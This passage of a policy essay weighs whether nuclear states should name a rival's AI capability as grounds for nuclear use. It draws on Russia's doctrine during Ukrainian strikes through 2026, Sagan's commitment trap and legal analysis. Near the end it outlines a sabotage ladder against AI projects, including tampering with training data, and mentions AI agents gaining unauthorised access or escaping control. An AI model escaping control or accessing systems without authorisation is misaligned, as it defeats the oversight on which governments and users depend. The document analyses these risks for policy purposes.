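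On 21 November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but the one fired at Dnipro did not, and Russia notified Washington shortly before the launch. Jack Watling of RUSI had predicted that the Western missiles "certainly will not" trigger a nuclear response.

The decree did not lead Biden to reverse his decision to allow ATACMS strikes inside Russia. Ukraine kept firing the missiles, and on 20 November it used British Storm Shadow missiles against Kursk. Putin's September warnings may have delayed Biden's decision by some weeks, but American officials had other reasons to wait. They had few missiles to spare, and they argued that Russia had already moved many aircraft out of range. When Biden lifted the ban, officials linked the decision to the arrival of North Korean troops. In 2025 the Pentagon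 again blocked ATACMS strikes inside Russia for several months, according to the Wall Street Journal. President Trump was then trying to bring Putin to peace talks, which explains the change at least as well as the new doctrine does.

### The attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched small drones from trucks smuggled deep into Russia and hit strategic bomber bases, including one in Siberia. Because these bombers are part of Russia's nuclear triad, along with its land-based missiles and submarines, the attack is the most useful case for judging an AI clause.

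According to The Independent's *Ukraine's drone attack on Russian warplanes was a serious blow*, Ukraine claimed that more than 40 aircraft were damaged or destroyed, about a third of the strategic bomber fleet, while Moscow admitted that several were. Videos on social media showed only a couple of bombers hit. Russia cannot replace most of the losses, because production of the Tu-95 and Tu-22M ended after the Soviet collapse. A later count, in Rondônia Dinâmica's *Ucrânia diz ter atingido bombardeiro nuclear em base na Rússia* (2026), was at least eight Tu-95s hit.

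AI had a small part in the operation. The SBU, the Ukrainian security service that ran it, said that operators flew the drones remotely, but that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route.

Condition 19(c), on sites critical to the nuclear response, fits Ukraine's attack on the bomber bases best, because destroyed bombers cannot take part in that response. But Russia keeps most of its deployed strategic warheads on land-based missiles and submarines, and Ukraine hit neither. Russia could still have retaliated against a nuclear strike that same evening, so on a natural reading the bases were not critical enough to meet the condition.

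Moscow could have argued that the attack met condition 19(c), because the doctrine does not specify how much of the nuclear response must be lost. But it would have had to present the damage as grave, and instead it played the damage down. Russia had also used the same bombers to launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine had an obvious reason to attack them other than disarming Russia. Condition 19(e), on massed air attack, fits badly because the drones took off inside Russia and never flew across its border.

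Some Russian commentators wanted a nuclear response. EuroZprávy.cz's *Jaká bude ruská odveta za zásah do triády?* quotes the Telegram channel Two Majors, which called the attack a reason for a nuclear strike and not merely a pretext. The television host Vladimir Solovyov said much the same. The government did not act on these calls. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the next day as planned. Putin told Trump by telephone that he would have to respond, and Russia bombarded Kyiv and other cities with conventional missiles and drones later that week.

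Ukraine had already hit a target that fit 19(c) more closely. In May 2024 its drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, one of the stations that would detect incoming nuclear missiles. The Washington Post reported that American officials told Kyiv they worried Russia might conclude that its deterrent against the United States was at risk. Russia did not invoke the condition then either. American officials seem to have taken the danger to Russia's nuclear forces seriously even though Moscow had not said that a threshold was near.

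Ukraine also kept attacking bombers. It hit Tu-95s at the Engels-2 base on 17 July and 28 August 2026. The base also has vaults for nuclear-armed cruise missiles, but Rondônia Dinâmica found no report of damage to them. Ukrainian military intelligence counted 38 combat-ready Tu-95s out of 47 in Russia's fleet, and 13 of 15 newer Tu-160s, but nobody has independently confirmed these figures. Volný's *Putinovy bombardéry mizí rychleji, než ukazovaly západní odhady* (2026) compares them with a US congressional estimate of about 58 strategic bombers in total, and adds that another Tu-95 crashed in September, apparently because of engine failure.

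Each Tu-95 lost is less than 3% of the usable fleet of that type, so no single attack marked the point at which the bomber force, let alone the whole deterrent, stopped working. Russia adapted by moving aircraft out of reach. Satellite images from 11 September, cited in Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026), showed 39 Tu-95s at Ukrainka in the Far East. According to the same article, which draws on The Telegraph, Russia must still choose between wearing the bombers out against Ukraine and saving them for a possible war with NATO.

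### The attacks of 2026

By 2026 Ukraine was attacking Russia on a much larger scale, mostly with its own weapons. In March, for the first time, it launched more long-range drones than Russia, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian milbloggers are furious about the Crimean Bridge attack* (2026). Ya Libnan's *Ukraine proves it can hit Russia almost anywhere* (2026), reprinted from Axios, reported in July that strikes on refineries had caused fuel shortages and that Putin had acknowledged "certain shortages".

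On 17 November missiles and drones brought down part of the bridge between Russia and Crimea. Russia's Defence Ministry said it had shot down 1,441 drones overnight, and Axadle's *Ukraine Strikes Bridge Linking Russia and Crimea in Unprecedented Attack* gives the previous record as 1,336, set the day before. If "massive launch" in condition 19(e) has any numerical meaning, this attack surely qualified. Moscow could also have cited 19(d) for the bridge, since Russia regards Crimea as its own territory.

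Peskov responded by promising to make the bridge "even better than before". Putin was due to meet Trump and Xi Jinping two days later, and the three leaders signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine Claims Airfield Strike Damaged Five Russian Warplanes* reports that about a week after the bridge attack, Putin said Russia would "inevitably" retaliate for the strikes on its energy industry. The article reports no nuclear threat from him.

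### Warnings and reassurances

Russian officials kept issuing nuclear warnings during these attacks. In his June warning to attackers without nuclear weapons, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov called the scenario a hypothetical extreme case but told Russia's opponents not to test its resolve, according to Vesti.bg (2026). In September Medvedev said of the doctrine, "This is not a scare tactic; it is reality." But he described nuclear use as a last resort, according to Yeni Şafak's *Medvedev says nuclear doctrine 'not a mere hint'*.

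In late September Russia said it was ready to use its whole arsenal, including nuclear weapons, if NATO made any attempt to isolate Kaliningrad from the rest of the country. finanzen.at's *Kremlsprecher* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, quotes the warning. The 2024 doctrine lists isolating Russian territory only as a military danger, so Russia had in effect treated it as a condition for nuclear use without amending the decree.

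NATO replied that its exercises were defensive. Its secretary general, Mark Rutte, said he did not consider a nuclear strike on the Baltic states a real risk. On 1 October Putin said that Russia would consider all available weapons if anyone directly attacked its territory, including Kaliningrad, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax (2026). The same day, a journalist asked Peskov whether all the nuclear talk meant that Russia was thinking of using the weapons, and he said no, according to the Russian news agency Interfax (2026). He also said that the warnings were probably not meant to be confrontational, according to Notimérica's *El Kremlin afirma que las advertencias a la OTAN* (2026).

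These statements can all be true, because a state can reserve the right to use a weapon without planning to use it. Ryabkov described what Russia might do if attacked, while Peskov described its present intentions. Medvedev's November article is harder to reconcile with the other statements. He wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, as Sanders (2026) reports in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*. Yet he too saw no direct need for one, and said that Moscow would weigh any response against the damage done.

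Russia may also have reassured Washington privately. Meduza's *Jared Kushner says Putin has shown ‘restraint’ in Ukraine* (2026) quotes Kushner, the American envoy, as saying that Putin "agreed not to use nuclear weapons" in the war. This is one negotiator's account of a private conversation, and neither government is known to have published such a promise. Two days after the interview appeared, Peskov called the nuclear triad a reliable guarantee of security in a "very, very hostile" environment.

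A government can gain from this mixture because the warnings keep foreign publics nervous and the reassurances limit the risk that a rival will panic. But a declared threshold depends on a penalty for backing down, and each reassurance lowers that penalty by making it easier for Moscow to do nothing after the next attack.

### Did the warnings work?

On one reading, Russia's declared thresholds failed as deterrents. Ukraine crossed one supposed red line after another, its attacks grew, and Russia responded with conventional weapons. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, takes this view. According to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel (2026), the institute argues that years of Ukrainian strikes and ground operations on Russian territory have not made nuclear use more likely. It also argues that Moscow issues nuclear threats to frighten Western publics and reduce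 their support for Ukraine. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists described the 2024 doctrine revision as part of "an almost desperate effort to be taken seriously".

The strongest evidence for this reading is the growth of the attacks from a few drones a night to more than a thousand. Ukrainian commanders would hardly have escalated this far if they had expected a nuclear response. But the absence of nuclear use so far is weaker evidence than it looks. If five crossings each carried an independent 5% risk of nuclear use, all five would still pass without it about 77% of the time. If the risk were 1% each, the figure would be 95%. Five crossings without nuclear use therefore barely distinguish between those two risks, although most governments would regard a 5% chance of nuclear war as intolerable.

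The other reading emphasises what the West held back. Nearly 33 months passed between the full-scale invasion and Biden's decision on long-range strikes. The Atlantic Council's *Ukrainian long-range drones are turning Russia’s size into a weakness* describes the allies' "deep reluctance" to authorise attacks inside Russia with Western weapons, and says Putin stepped in several times when they seemed close to supplying long-range missiles. Axios also names Western restrictions as one reason Ukraine's campaign took so long. As German chancellor, Olaf Scholz refused to send Taurus cruise missiles because he feared Germany would be drawn into the war.

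Fear of escalation clearly influenced these decisions, but the effect of nuclear fears specifically is harder to isolate, because Western governments also worried about conventional attacks on NATO, their own small weapons stocks and public opinion. In October 2025 Putin called Trump the day before Zelensky came to Washington to ask for Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Trump did not agree to supply them. The call may have influenced Trump, but he also said the United States needed the missiles itself.

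If the threats did restrain the West, they also created a problem for Moscow, because Ukraine could not count on Western missiles and built its own. Western governments lost much of their control over where Ukraine aimed those. The threats worked best on countries that could refuse Ukraine's requests without much harm to themselves, and poorly on Ukraine, which was fighting for survival and already under Russian bombardment.

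Supporters of the second reading add that Ukraine never reached Russia's real threshold. The best evidence for this is from autumn 2022, when Putin reportedly considered nuclear use during Ukraine's counteroffensive. US intelligence put the chance at 50%, according to the Belfer Center. Neither of Russia's published documents provided for nuclear use in that situation, because the fighting was inside Ukraine's 1991 borders. If the report is accurate, the risk of nuclear use was highest when no published condition applied, and lower during several later events that arguably met the conditions. Putin may have cared more about the collapse of his army than about any event listed in the documents.

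The cases cannot settle the argument, because nobody knows what would have happened without the threats. Western governments sent weapons gradually, watched how Russia reacted, and avoided the steps they judged too dangerous, so those steps do not appear in any list of crossings. Private American warnings to Moscow, and Chinese and Indian opposition to nuclear use, may also have restrained Putin. All the events come from one war and mostly one decision-maker, so they are closer to a single case than to five or six.

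Russia's change of wording from "very existence" to "critical threat" seems to have made little difference. No major Western or Ukrainian decision is known to have depended on it. Governments looked at Russia's forces, private messages and earlier behaviour, and the White House said in November 2024 that it saw no change in Russia's nuclear posture.

### What carries over to an AI clause

All these events involved visible acts, such as troops crossing a border, missiles landing and aircraft burning, yet governments still disagreed about the basic facts. Russia claimed that Ukrainian drones tried to hit Putin's residence in December 2025, and Kushner believes the attack made Putin pull back from negotiations. The CIA judged that the residence was not the target, according to Mediafax's *Emisarul american Jared Kushner a spus că Putin a asigurat SUA*. Governments that cannot agree on where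 drones were heading are unlikely to agree on what an unreleased AI model could do to a submarine fleet.

Russia's restraint after the bomber attack would also make a clause triggered by possession of an AI capability less credible. Moscow did not use nuclear weapons when its bombers were destroyed, so a rival could reasonably doubt that it would use them over an AI system that had harmed nobody. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have disarmed Russia, whereas a much stronger rival with a working counterforce system might be able to. The attack is therefore better evidence of how Russia responds to limited damage to its nuclear force than of how it would respond to the approach of a disarming strike.

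The gradual loss of Russia's bombers is a closer parallel to a rival's AI progress, which would probably also come in small steps. Ukraine removed part of Russia's nuclear force one or two aircraft at a time, and Russia never judged any single loss worth a nuclear response.

The West's caution over missiles is the part of this record that applies least to AI. An American president could withhold ATACMS with one decision, which required little sacrifice from the United States and which he could later reverse. Halting the work of several private AI companies would be harder, especially with no attack under way to make the danger feel real.

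## What the declaration costs, and what else could serve the same end

An AI clause might make nuclear war more likely without slowing a rival's AI programme. A government considering one has to weigh both possibilities, then ask whether another measure would protect its nuclear forces at less risk.

### The commitment trap

In the 1990s American officials deliberately left open whether they would answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, argued that this policy created a "commitment trap" that made the United States more likely to use nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have chosen not to.

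Sagan lists five things that make a threat believable: the interests at stake, the likely military response, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the action, and the reputation the leader would lose by not following through. A rival can estimate the first four without hearing any threat, and it will discount statements designed to change its estimate. A new threat therefore mainly affects the fifth. Sagan writes that a deterrent threat "does not just reflect a commitment to retaliate; it creates a commitment". That commitment strengthens deterrence, but it also makes the leader more likely to carry out the threat if deterrence fails.

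His main example is Cuba. President Kennedy's warnings of September 1962 were vague about what he would do. Yet on 19 October General Maxwell Taylor told him that American strength everywhere depended on credibility, which the United States would lose if it did not respond, and Kennedy agreed. A president who had published an AI clause could hear the same argument from his generals when a rival announced a new model.

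Officials can also make a threat more definite than leaders intended. In April 1996 a Pentagon official, Harold Smith, said the B-61 bomb would be the "nuclear weapon of choice" against a suspected chemical weapons plant that Libya was building at Tarhunah. He was hinting at a nuclear attack on a capability, and the Pentagon had to announce that it was not considering one. Two years later the head of Strategic Command told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" if rogue states used weapons of mass destruction, although official policy was only that they might be.

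Supporters of a clause could answer that leaders are often not bound by their nuclear threats. President George H. W. Bush decided before the 1991 Gulf War not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, and kept that decision secret. Several of Russia's published thresholds for nuclear use have been crossed since 2024 without a nuclear response. But a threat deters less if a leader can easily abandon it, so a government cannot count on both the clause's full deterrent effect and the freedom to ignore it.

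### Acting on a false alarm

In the earlier illustrative calculation, nearly three-quarters of the alarms were false. Intelligence analysts would have to deal with a false report about a rival's AI in any case, but if the president had published a clause, the report would also raise the question of whether he meant it.

Sagan makes a similar point about Kennedy's speech of 22 October 1962, which promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba. The promise may have discouraged a deliberate launch, but it would also have pressured Kennedy to retaliate after an accidental launch or a mistaken report of one.

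A third party might cause a false alarm on purpose. Sagan worried that one of America's enemies could stage a biological attack and frame another for it. Under an AI clause, someone who wanted two nuclear states to fight could similarly plant evidence of a forbidden system or disguise the origin of a cyberattack.

In most cases the president would still have time to check, because a rival's possession of an AI system does not require a response within minutes. This argument is weaker for an attack on NC3, where waiting might mean losing the ability to respond.

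### A rival that hurries, hides or disperses its work

A threatened rival could speed up its AI development. If it expected the danger to be greatest just before its system was ready, it would have a reason to shorten that period, perhaps by cutting safety tests.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In their example, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, and they reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the AI race, but the example is useful for examining a threat.

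Suppose the clause adds an expected penalty for racing. If the declaring state is not racing, its rival gets 4 minus the penalty by racing and 3 by holding back, so any penalty above 1 is enough to stop it. If the declaring state is racing too, the rival gets 2 minus the penalty by racing and 0 by holding back, so the penalty must exceed 2. On these numbers, the declaring state needs a threat twice as strong if it continues its own AI programme as it does if it holds back.

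The rival could also hide its progress. Much of what outsiders know about American AI comes from what companies publish about their tests, such as OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber level. A government that thought such announcements might provoke a nuclear threat could tell companies to stop making them. The declaring state would then have less evidence for judging whether the rival had reached the declared threshold.

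The rival could achieve a similar effect by dividing its work among many smaller data centres and keeping copies of its models abroad. Moving the work underground would be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Sagan describes another form of dispersal, in which leaders delegate authority over weapons. Evidence from the Gulf War suggests that Saddam Hussein gave a special unit advance permission to use chemical and biological weapons if a nuclear attack destroyed Baghdad. A leader who fears a nuclear strike on the capital has a reason to let more people act without orders, and doing so makes an accident or a mistake more likely.

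The declaration might not speed up AI development much, because American and Chinese companies are already competing hard. It could have a larger effect on secrecy, since many of those companies still publish a great deal.

### A reason to strike first

Under the clause, a rival might face a nuclear attack even if it attacked nobody. In a crisis, that could make the rival more willing to strike the declaring state's forces first.

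Suppose a nuclear attack would do 1,000 units of damage to the rival. Striking first would make war certain but reduce the damage to 400. The rival would gain by striking first only if it thought the chance of being attacked was above 40%. If the declaring state's forces were so well protected that a first strike reduced the damage only to 950, that estimate would have to exceed 95%.

The clause is most dangerous when the fear behind it is justified, because a rival with a working AI-enabled counterforce system has the most to gain from striking first, and the clause gives it another reason to consider it. Against today's large arsenals, the published clause alone would hardly raise the rival's expectation of being attacked enough to prompt a first strike. The danger would grow if the declaring state also put its forces on alert to show that it was serious, since the rival might not be able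 to tell the alert from preparations for an attack.

### The same clause turned around

Other states could copy the clause. If Russia declared that AI systems able to find its nuclear forces might justify nuclear use, Britain could say the same about Russian systems for tracking British submarines, which carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons. Pakistan, which has not pledged to refrain from using nuclear weapons first, could make a similar declaration about Indian AI systems.

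A broadly worded Russian clause would also cover China, one of the two leaders in AI and Russia's most important partner. Moscow could exclude China by referring only to a "potential adversary", as its doctrine already does, but Beijing might still dislike a rule that treated leadership in AI as grounds for nuclear use.

The arms control lawyer George Bunn, whom Sagan quotes, raised a related objection to American policy. If the country with the world's strongest conventional forces says it needs nuclear weapons to answer a chemical attack, weaker countries can more easily say they need them too. Defenders of the policy replied that states build nuclear weapons because of threats in their own region. Sagan thought doctrine had some influence on these decisions, though nobody could say how much.

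A state far behind in AI would have little to lose at first if its rival adopted a matching clause. But it presumably hopes to catch up, and the more it succeeded, the more closely its own AI programme would fit the conditions for nuclear use that it had introduced.

### Damage to other threats

If a state declared an AI threshold and then didn't carry out its threat when a rival crossed it, its other nuclear threats might also become less credible. Its threats to respond to invasion and missile attack matter more to its survival than the AI clause does, so the declaration would risk a valuable reputation for a doubtful gain.

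Scholars disagree about how much of this damage is real. Some argue that governments judge a threat mainly by the interests and military power involved at the time. If so, a rival would not conclude from an ignored AI clause that it could safely invade. But Sagan notes that even scholars who think leaders worry too much about reputation agree that they do worry about it. This worry is enough to produce the commitment trap.

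An exposed bluff can also lead to more explicit threats later. When American memoirs revealed that Bush had ruled out nuclear use in 1991, Sagan expected future presidents to threaten more explicitly so that rivals would not assume they were bluffing again. A state that did not use nuclear weapons after a rival met its AI condition might feel similar pressure to strengthen the wording of its other conditions.

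### The legal position

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". An AI clause would have to fit within that right, unless the Security Council had authorised force.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if that use of force would itself be unlawful. The court did not treat possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat in itself. Whether a policy of deterrence is an unlawful threat depends on the use it envisages, including whether that use would be necessary and proportionate.

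The court also found that nuclear use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether such use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven judges who voted against it thought nuclear use was unlawful in every circumstance. The opinion is not binding, though governments and lawyers still rely on it.

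A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent would probably appeal to this gap, arguing that its survival was at stake if a rival could disarm it. But the gap concerns extreme cases of self-defence, so the state would still have to show that it was defending itself, and a rival's possession of a technology is weak evidence of that. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the same court said that no general rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless the state has accepted the limit. No treaty in force forbids a country to build advanced AI or a submarine-tracking network.

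Some governments claim a right to act before an attack lands. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an act required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The possibility that a rival might someday use an AI system against nuclear forces does not meet this test. Israel used only conventional weapons when it raided Iraq's reactor, and the Security Council still condemned the raid unanimously.

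A state cannot widen its rights under the UN Charter by rewriting its own policy, so Medvedev's argument that Russian doctrine in effect allows pre-emption does not solve the legal problem. The doctrine of belligerent reprisal, which Sagan describes, does not solve it either. It allows a state to respond to another's breach of an agreement by breaking a different one, if the response is proportionate and necessary to stop the breach, but a rival that builds AI has not broken any agreement.

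The clause could also conflict with the 1995 pledges to non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it covered any state with a certain AI capability, it might one day cover Japan or South Korea. A clause limited to attacks on NC3 has a much better legal basis when the attack involves missiles, but lawyers still disagree about when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack.

No court could stop a nuclear state from publishing an AI clause, so the immediate cost of its legal weakness would be diplomatic.

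### After the Shenzhen statement

Writing a rival's AI capability into the declared conditions for nuclear use became more diplomatically damaging on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a "Declaration toward Peace" (News, *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won*, 2026). All three governments published the text, which says that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, traces that sentence to President Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and the American-Soviet statement at Geneva in 1985.

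A state could add an AI clause without contradicting the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", since governments that repeat it also keep nuclear weapons to deter attack. In January 2022 all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty signed a statement containing that sentence. They also said that nuclear weapons should serve to defend, deter aggression and prevent war, according to the Russian text that TASS published. A clause triggered by possession would fit the 2022 statement badly, because a rival that has only built an AI capability has not committed aggression. Russia widened its conditions for nuclear use less than three years after signing the statement.

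The Shenzhen declaration leaves out the reference to defence. It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* notes that it sets no deadline and commits nobody to a new treaty. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that Putin acknowledged nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but asked for action on disarmament.

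Even so, any of the three states would find it awkward to publish a new ground for nuclear use soon after signing. The others could accuse it of bad faith or delay the promised talks. Those talks matter more now because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

### A break-even calculation

In *Correspondence*, a later exchange about his article, Sagan asked whether better deterrence was worth a higher chance of nuclear use if deterrence failed. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the answer depends on.

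Suppose a government assigns a loss of 40 to its rival crossing the AI threshold and a loss of 100 to a nuclear war. If the clause cuts the chance of the rival crossing by 5 percentage points, it reduces the expected loss by 0.05 × 40, or 2.0. If it also raises the chance of nuclear war by 2 percentage points, it adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 100, or 2.0, which cancels the reduction.

The result depends heavily on how much worse nuclear war is than a rival's lead in AI.

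| Value placed on nuclear war | Rise in the chance of war that cancels the gain |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points |
| 400 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points |

The two changes in probability are also connected. In the earlier credibility model, a declaration raised the chance that the state would act from 10/110 to 20/110, or from about 9% to about 18%. Suppose the rival would cross the threshold with a probability of 85% without the clause and 80% with it. The chance of nuclear war would then rise from 0.85 × 10/110, or 7.7%, to 0.80 × 20/110, or 14.5%, because the rival would still probably cross and would then face a state twice as likely to act. With war valued at 100, the added risk of war is a loss of 6.8, against a gain of 2.0 from the lower chance of crossing. The clause would break even only if it reduced the chance of crossing to about 72%, and it would have to halve the original 85%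 to keep the chance of war from rising.

Nobody can estimate these inputs well. There is no record of AI thresholds to show how many rivals would stop. The added risk of war depends on false alarms, pressure on leaders and the rival's fear of attack, all of which are uncertain. How bad the AI loss would be depends on whether the rival's system could disarm the state or would only give the rival an economic lead. Sagan similarly concluded that nuclear threats could deter the use of chemical weapons, but that nobody could know precisely how much deterrence they added against a particular opponent.

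The calculation is still useful for comparing policies. A measure that gave the same protection with less added risk of war would be better than the clause, whatever the exact numbers.

### Other ways to protect the deterrent

| Measure | What it protects | Main risk or limit |
|---|---|---|
| More survivable forces | The ability to retaliate against any kind of attack | High cost, years of work, possible arms race |
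| Warning about attacks on NC3 | Warning and command systems | Leaves AI development alone; cyberattacks are hard to judge |
| Private warning | The interest named in the message | The rival may ignore or misread it |
| Threatened sabotage of AI projects | The state's position before its rival gains a decisive lead | Retaliation and escalation |
| Restraint by the leading state | The lagging state's survival | Promises may weaken as the leader's power grows |
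| US-China AI dialogue | Both countries, against misread AI incidents | Sets no limits on AI and leaves out Russia |

More survivable forces would address the danger most directly, because they work whether or not the rival believes a threat. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, an attack on a shared command link left about a 10.5% chance that the state could not retaliate. Adding 20 launchers would reduce that only to about 10.2%, while adding a backup link that failed independently 10% of the time would reduce it to about 1.6%. Building such a link takes time and money, but it does not threaten anyone, whereas a rival might see extra missiles as preparation for a first strike.

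AI could also help the defender. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says AI might detect an attack faster and so give a president a few more minutes to decide. Faster warnings would help only if they were reliable. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy in the same administration, argues that keeping AI out of nuclear command, control and communications would be a mistake, and that the essential limit is human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

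A public warning about attacks on NC3 would cost much less than new forces, and it would be less of a problem if rivals copied it. If Russia, China and the United States all issued one, they could turn the warnings into a mutual promise not to attack nuclear command systems. The commitment trap would remain, because a leader could still misjudge a cyberattack and feel bound to respond. But it would take effect only after something had happened to the systems.

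### Private warnings

A government could instead tell its rival privately which systems it fears. It could be more specific than in a published doctrine, and it could drop the warning later without public embarrassment. But because the warning would be easy to drop, the rival might not believe it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", meaning that a government gives up nothing by making them, and private threats have the same weakness.

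The Gulf War shows how hard it is to judge whether such warnings work. In January 1991 Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz. Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that chemical or biological attacks could bring a nuclear response. He also threatened, much more clearly, to remove the Iraqi government. Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials later said the nuclear threat was the reason.

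Sagan doubts their account, because Saddam Hussein gained sympathy by presenting himself as the victim of nuclear threats. Saying he had saved Iraqis from nuclear attack was also less embarrassing than admitting he had feared losing power. Bush had warned Saddam in a letter that month against chemical and biological attacks, terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil installations, but Iraq still ordered terrorist attacks and set fire to the oil fields.

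A private warning about AI would be hard to judge for similar reasons. If the rival never deployed the feared system, the warning might have deterred it, or the system might not have worked.

### Threatening sabotage

A state could instead rely on the sabotage threats of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- espionage against AI developers;
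- covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
- physical attacks on those sites;
- wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states already have this ability. The lower steps are more believable than a nuclear threat, since a state can take them without expecting nuclear retaliation. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, which helps disguise sabotage.

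To keep deterrence between AI rivals stable, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states make the escalation ladder clear to one another, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. It also suggests that governments agree not to protect their data centres too well, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the superpowers' defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

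MIRI's and AI Frontiers' objections about recognising a dangerous project in time apply at every step, and the attacks might not end the programme. Patell and Guest add that forecasts of preventive conflict over AI vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely.

Sabotage would not remove the nuclear danger either. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, and probably illegal. The victim could retaliate against the attacker's own AI industry or military bases. But a state that starts with covert sabotage can stop escalating after any step, and a mistake at an early step would waste computing time and money without killing anyone.

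### Restraint by the leading state

The leader in AI could instead try to reduce its rivals' fear. Patell, of the research group GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI gave it the power. They claim only that this policy deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best. They also criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that states cannot trust one another with superintelligence and not considering whether a government could build that trust deliberately.

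Patell and Guest give two reasons why promises of restraint are hard to believe. A penalty that matters today might mean little to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Leaders can also be replaced, or change their minds once they have more power.

Spending money to prove good intentions would not help much. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals calm until its advantage was complete, so it would be willing to spend at least as much. A public promise would be somewhat harder to break, but voters might not punish a president for breaking one made to a foreign adversary.

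Their more practical suggestions include a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force and rules telling American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. More speculatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its promise. The amount at risk would have to be very large to matter, and an American government with powerful AI might take the chips back by force. Rivals would also struggle to confirm that restrictions on American AI systems were working or that no secret systems existed.

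Complete reassurance may not be necessary, however. Rivals don't know whether AI can give anyone decisive power, whether the United States will gain that power, or whether it would use it to destroy them. Suppose a rival puts the first chance at 30%, the second at 50% if the first holds, and the third at 40% if both hold. The overall danger is then 6%. If measures to reassure the rival halve the last figure, the danger falls to 3%, which might be enough to make a preventive attack look foolish. If the rival were certain about the first two, the same measures would leave a danger of 20%. Restraint is therefore easier to demonstrate early, while the leader's future advantage is still in doubt.

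A lagging state cannot impose any of this, but it could ask for it. It might offer to leave AI out of its nuclear doctrine if the leading state accepted limits on systems for tracking the lagging state's submarines.

### The US-China AI dialogue

The United States and China began a more modest effort in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They planned the next exchange for November. That month the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China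 Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The channel could reduce the risk of misreading an AI accident as an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests the channel might cover an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. A warning that an agent had escaped control could give the other government a reason to wait before retaliating, though that government would have to decide whether to believe the warning.

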